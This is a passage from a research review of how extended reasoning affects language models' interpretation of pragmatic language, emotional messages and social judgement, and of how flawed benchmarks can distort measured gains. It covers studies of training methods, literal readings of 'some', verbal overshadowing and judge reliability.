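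If this explanation is right, the damage should appear even when thinking is off, because it comes from the training. It should also be worst where people disagree.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how training on mathematics affects other abilities. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had not yet been trained as a chatbot, on the same mathematics problems. One version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct answer. The other two learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, written with thinking on for one version and off for the other.

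| Average score | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, thinking on | Imitation, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Other abilities | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

These averages are calculated from the individual scores because some of the averages printed in the paper don't match them. "Other abilities" covers answering questions about a conversation, using common sense, following instructions and spotting invented facts.

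Training models to imitate worked solutions damaged these abilities, but rewarding them for reaching the one right answer did not. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 published reasoning models. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities more consistently, while those trained by imitation often lost some. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the models' internal activity and word choices less than imitation did.

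The averages make the benefit of reinforcement learning look more general than it is. About 60% of the gain in other abilities came from the questions about a conversation, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Part of that rise may come from learning the answer format the test requires, since the base model started so low. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. None of the tests was about emotions or relationships.

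Still, the DeepSeek-R1 family's poor predictions of annotator disagreement may come from training by imitation rather than from rewarding one right answer. Most of those models learned by imitating R1, and imitation is the method that hurt performance here.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence closer to conversation. If someone says, "Some of my cousins asked how I was," most listeners conclude that not all of them did, although the sentence is also logically true if every cousin asked. The researchers gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. Answering "yes" reflects the everyday reading, and "no" the literal one.

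Several models were tested at successive stages of training, without letting them reason before answering. OLMo-3's base model chose the everyday reading 75.6% of the time. The rate fell to 39.7% after the model was trained to imitate chains of thought, but was 78.2% when the same base model was instead trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. For Tülu-3, the drop came from preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between replies. Later training with verifiable rewards did not change the rate.

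Kou and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the training recipe, though some of their figures fit the worry about single right answers. The last stage of reinforcement learning lowered the rate of everyday readings from 53.8% to 32.1% in the thinking version of OLMo-3, and from 37.2% to 24.4% in OLMo-2. But a Qwen model trained to imitate R1 chose the everyday reading 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for its base model. These results vary too much for either verifiable rewards or imitation to be a general cause of literal-mindedness.

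### Reasoning that defends a first impression

A model might form an impression of the wedding message at once, for example that the user feels guilty, and then spend its whole chain of thought defending it. Reasoning would add confidence and detail but not understanding. In that case, turning thinking on or cutting the chain short should rarely change the answer.

Chochlakis and colleagues' experiment with scrambled examples supports this for older models, whose emotion labels stayed close to the ones they would have given anyway. The survey of reasoning models also describes evidence that when a model reviews its work, it mostly confirms the answer it already has. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each written step changes a model's chance of reaching a particular result. It tests the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 100 examples from Scruples, a collection of moral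 anecdotes. When the prompt included a cue, most of the model's steps had no real influence on the result.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) finds a similar weakness outside the social domain. When three Claude models and Qwen3-32B judged sources, spurious numbers swayed them about as much as a plausible method did. This happened with thinking on and off, so reasoning did not correct the mistake.

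Kou and colleagues' main experiment shows that reasoning can also overturn a model's first interpretation. They varied how much each model reasoned and recorded how it interpreted "some" and "or". In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning led to more literal readings of at least one of the two words. Four models showed the opposite effect. GPT-5's rate of literal readings was about 20 percentage points higher at high effort than at minimal effort.

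The researchers then cut the reasoning chains at different points and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with no reasoning and 52.0% after 128 tokens, but only 1.1% at the end of its chain. In 67% of the chains, the model would have given the everyday reading if stopped at some early point, but finished with the literal one. Qwen3-32B's rate fell without rising first.

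As it reasoned, the model moved away from the meaning most listeners would understand, which it would not have done if it were merely defending its first impression. Using its early answer recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not much. On one held-out set of questions, accuracy on the everyday reading rose from 1.2% to 20.5%.

Reasoning can also correct a first reading that is too literal. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped in this way with questions about social intent. It hurt on some questions about physics and the scope of words, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. Whether a first impression persists through a long chain of thought depends on the model and the question.

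### Cues that resist wording

In a 1990 experiment, people who had described a face were worse at recognising it afterwards than people who hadn't, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. A model that spells out its judgement might similarly miss patterns that can't be put into words.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on models. They predicted that a chain of thought would hurt on tasks where verbal thinking makes people worse and the limitation responsible also applies to models. They chose six tasks where verbal thinking makes people worse, and expected the limitation to apply to models in three of them. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

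| Task | Same limitation expected in models? | Direct → chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether letter strings follow a hidden pattern | Yes | 87.5% → 64.4% |
| Find the same person among five faces | Yes | 64.0% → 51.2% |
| Learn labels that have exceptions | Yes | 2.9 → 12.5 passes through the list |
| Spot a logical contradiction | No | 53.2% → 93.9% |
| Compare water levels in tilted cups | No | 38% → 40% |
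| Choose the best of four apartments | No | 80% → 87% |

The contradiction score covers one of three sets of sentences, and the apartment score covers the easiest choices. In the task with exceptions, a simple rule predicted most of the labels, and GPT-4o kept relying on it when it reasoned, even though the correct answers had appeared earlier in the conversation.

The study's best-known result is that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on the letter strings, 36.3 points below GPT-4o's 94.0%. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points with reasoning is better evidence because it comes from a single model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse on the letter strings.

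The second condition also leaves the researchers a lot of room for judgement. They decided which limitations models share with people, and they acknowledge that their changes to the other three tasks may have removed the effect. The preprint reports no negative effects on those tasks, although Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% on the contradictions task. In the published version, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe those results as a mix of positive, neutral and negative.

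*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) later applied the idea to social psychology. Tests of implicit bias measure associations, such as those between social groups and traits, that people may not state openly. If models pick up these associations the way they pick up the pattern in letter strings, reasoning should change their results on bias tests too. The paper reports that reasoning reduced bias only in some cases, and that this explanation has important limits. Here, relying less on a learned association is an improvement.

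Verbal overshadowing is a poor explanation for failures in text chat. Liu and colleagues note that the effect in people did not extend to things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement, and the message about the wedding is already in words. The explanation is more plausible for a tone of voice or a facial expression, and it fits the "thinking paradox" in models that recognise emotions from several kinds of input. But researchers would still need to show that the model perceived the expression correctly before it began to describe it.

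### What studies of people can tell us about models

In other research on people, Ma-Kellams and Lerner (2016) found that those who thought systematically judged others' feelings more accurately than those who relied on intuition. Another finding, which is disputed, is that people cooperate more when they follow their intuition. This resembles GPT-4o becoming less generous after a chain of thought. Research on people therefore offers parallels both for the view that extended reasoning helps and for the view that it hurts.

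*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats human intuition as a short chain of thought or none, and deliberation as a long one. But this similarity doesn't show that longer reasoning affects people and models for the same reasons. People choosing an apartment from memory do worse when they deliberate, probably because they can't hold all the details in mind. A model has all the details in its context, and reasoning helped most of the models Liu and colleagues tested on that task.

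For words like "some", more thought seems to make people less literal, but it made most of the tested models more literal. Kou and colleagues describe experiments in which people under time pressure or with a memory task chose the everyday reading less often, though other researchers contest this.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives another reason for caution. R1 resembled human readers in that it wrote longer reasoning chains for sentences people find hard to process. But it also often wrote about 1,000 tokens, and sometimes about 3,000, for simple control sentences that a person could read with far less thought.

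Human studies are still useful for choosing what to test. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using them this way, and Liu and colleagues found three tasks this way on which reasoning hurt models. Ma-Kellams and Lerner's result is a reason to test whether thinking helps models recognise feelings. It doesn't show that thinking will help, because a model learns its "intuition" and "deliberation" from text and training rewards, and a developer can change either one.

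### Treating a person's trouble as a problem to solve

Mathematics problems and programming tasks require a solution. A model trained on large numbers of them may respond to a sad message in the same way, by identifying the problem, listing the options and recommending one, when the user may only want someone to acknowledge how they feel. If this happens, we would expect extended reasoning to produce more advice and less acknowledgement, and to do the most harm to users who want the chatbot to listen.

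OpenAI's o3 sometimes fits this description, as when it gave a simulated user in SAGE a list of explanations and exercises. But that user's mood improved slightly, so even this example is weak evidence of harm.

RLVER's results contradict the prediction more directly, because the version that replied without thinking kept offering practical help to a user who wanted encouragement, while the thinking version did not. The two versions had different style instructions, though, which may explain the difference. Gueorguieva and colleagues also found advice in nearly all replies from models that don't reason first, so models can habitually try to solve problems without a chain of thought.

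Reasoning may still make a model treat language too much like a logic exercise. "Some" and "or" have precise meanings in logic, and most models Kou and colleagues tested moved towards those meanings as they reasoned longer. If models treated the whole conversation this way, they should also have become worse at understanding indirect remarks. For example, if someone asks, "Did you leave fingerprints?", the reply "I wore gloves" implies that the answer is no.

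On one set of such indirect answers, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 percentage points, and none of the 14 models tested got significantly worse. Thinking also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on figurative language by 10.7 points. The problem therefore seems to affect particular words that look like logic, and reasoning can still help a model understand what someone means in the same conversation.

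Researchers could better test the problem-solving explanation by using SAGE's hidden intentions. They would run one model with thinking on and off, give both modes the same style instructions, and compare the results separately for users who want advice and users who want a listener. If thinking improved results for the first group and worsened them for the second, the problem-solving framing would be a likely cause. Instructing the model to find out what the user wants before suggesting anything might then be enough to fix the problem.

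### Real gains that poor tests hide

Reasoning may help AI on interpersonal tasks more than test scores indicate. The output limit that Gong and colleagues set may have caused many of the losses they reported, and shortcuts in Hi-ToM can hide the benefit of tracking people's beliefs. If flaws like these explain the weak results, the measured gains from reasoning should grow as tests improve.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) examines where extra thinking helps on a more carefully built test of 820 original problems, which combine several kinds of reasoning with widely available knowledge. In one problem, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 whose letterhead has a ZIP code, and the model has to notice that ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963. Judge models grade most of the answers against separate criteria, with a median of six per problem.

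GIM measures ability on a logarithmic scale. On a typical problem, a gain of 0.8 would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, and a gain of 0.35 would raise it to about 59%. The table shows the average gains when models moved from low to high thinking, for some of the labels the problem writers assigned.

| Label | Gain from low to high thinking |
|---|---|
| Temporal reasoning | 0.81 |
| Intuitive | 0.80 |
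| Lateral thinking | 0.72 |
| Planning | 0.69 |
| Web search | 0.37 |
| Biology | 0.34 |
| Geography | 0.33 |

On GIM, extra thinking helped on average for every label with enough problems to measure. The gains were about twice as large for reasoning problems as for knowledge problems, and few other labels gained more than "intuitive". This counts against the idea that reasoning helps with formal problems and intuition is better for the rest. But GIM has no category for emotions or relationships, and an "intuitive" problem about objects in space may have little in common with an argument between sisters.

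Patel and colleagues also show how failed responses can make more thinking look harmful. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.620 at high effort to 0.616 at extra high, because more of its responses failed to arrive. When the researchers treated those responses as missing instead of wrong, extra high scored slightly higher than high. At the highest settings, a few models failed to respond 8% to 13% of the time. This is a real problem for users, but a different one from bad judgement.

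Unreliable marking can also make a gain look smaller. Suppose reasoning raises the share of good replies by 10 percentage points, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of replies, both with and without reasoning. The measured gain is 10 × (1 − 2 × 0.2), or 6 points. GIM's judges agreed most on quantitative problems (a kappa of 0.87) and least on more subjective categories, including one on language and intent. Tests of emotional support may understate a real effect even more.

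Random errors like these shrink a difference but don't reverse it, so they can't explain consistent losses. Flawed answer formats can't explain everything either. Models read "some" and "or" literally under different stopping methods, and 21 of 24 did so when they chose among three options instead of answering yes or no. But the format did matter for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which became less literal with more thinking in one format and more literal in the other.

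Poor tests can also show gains that aren't real. This may have happened in RLVER, where the simulated user rewarded exactly what the thinking model's prompt asked for. With a better simulator, the measured benefit of reasoning could grow or mostly disappear.
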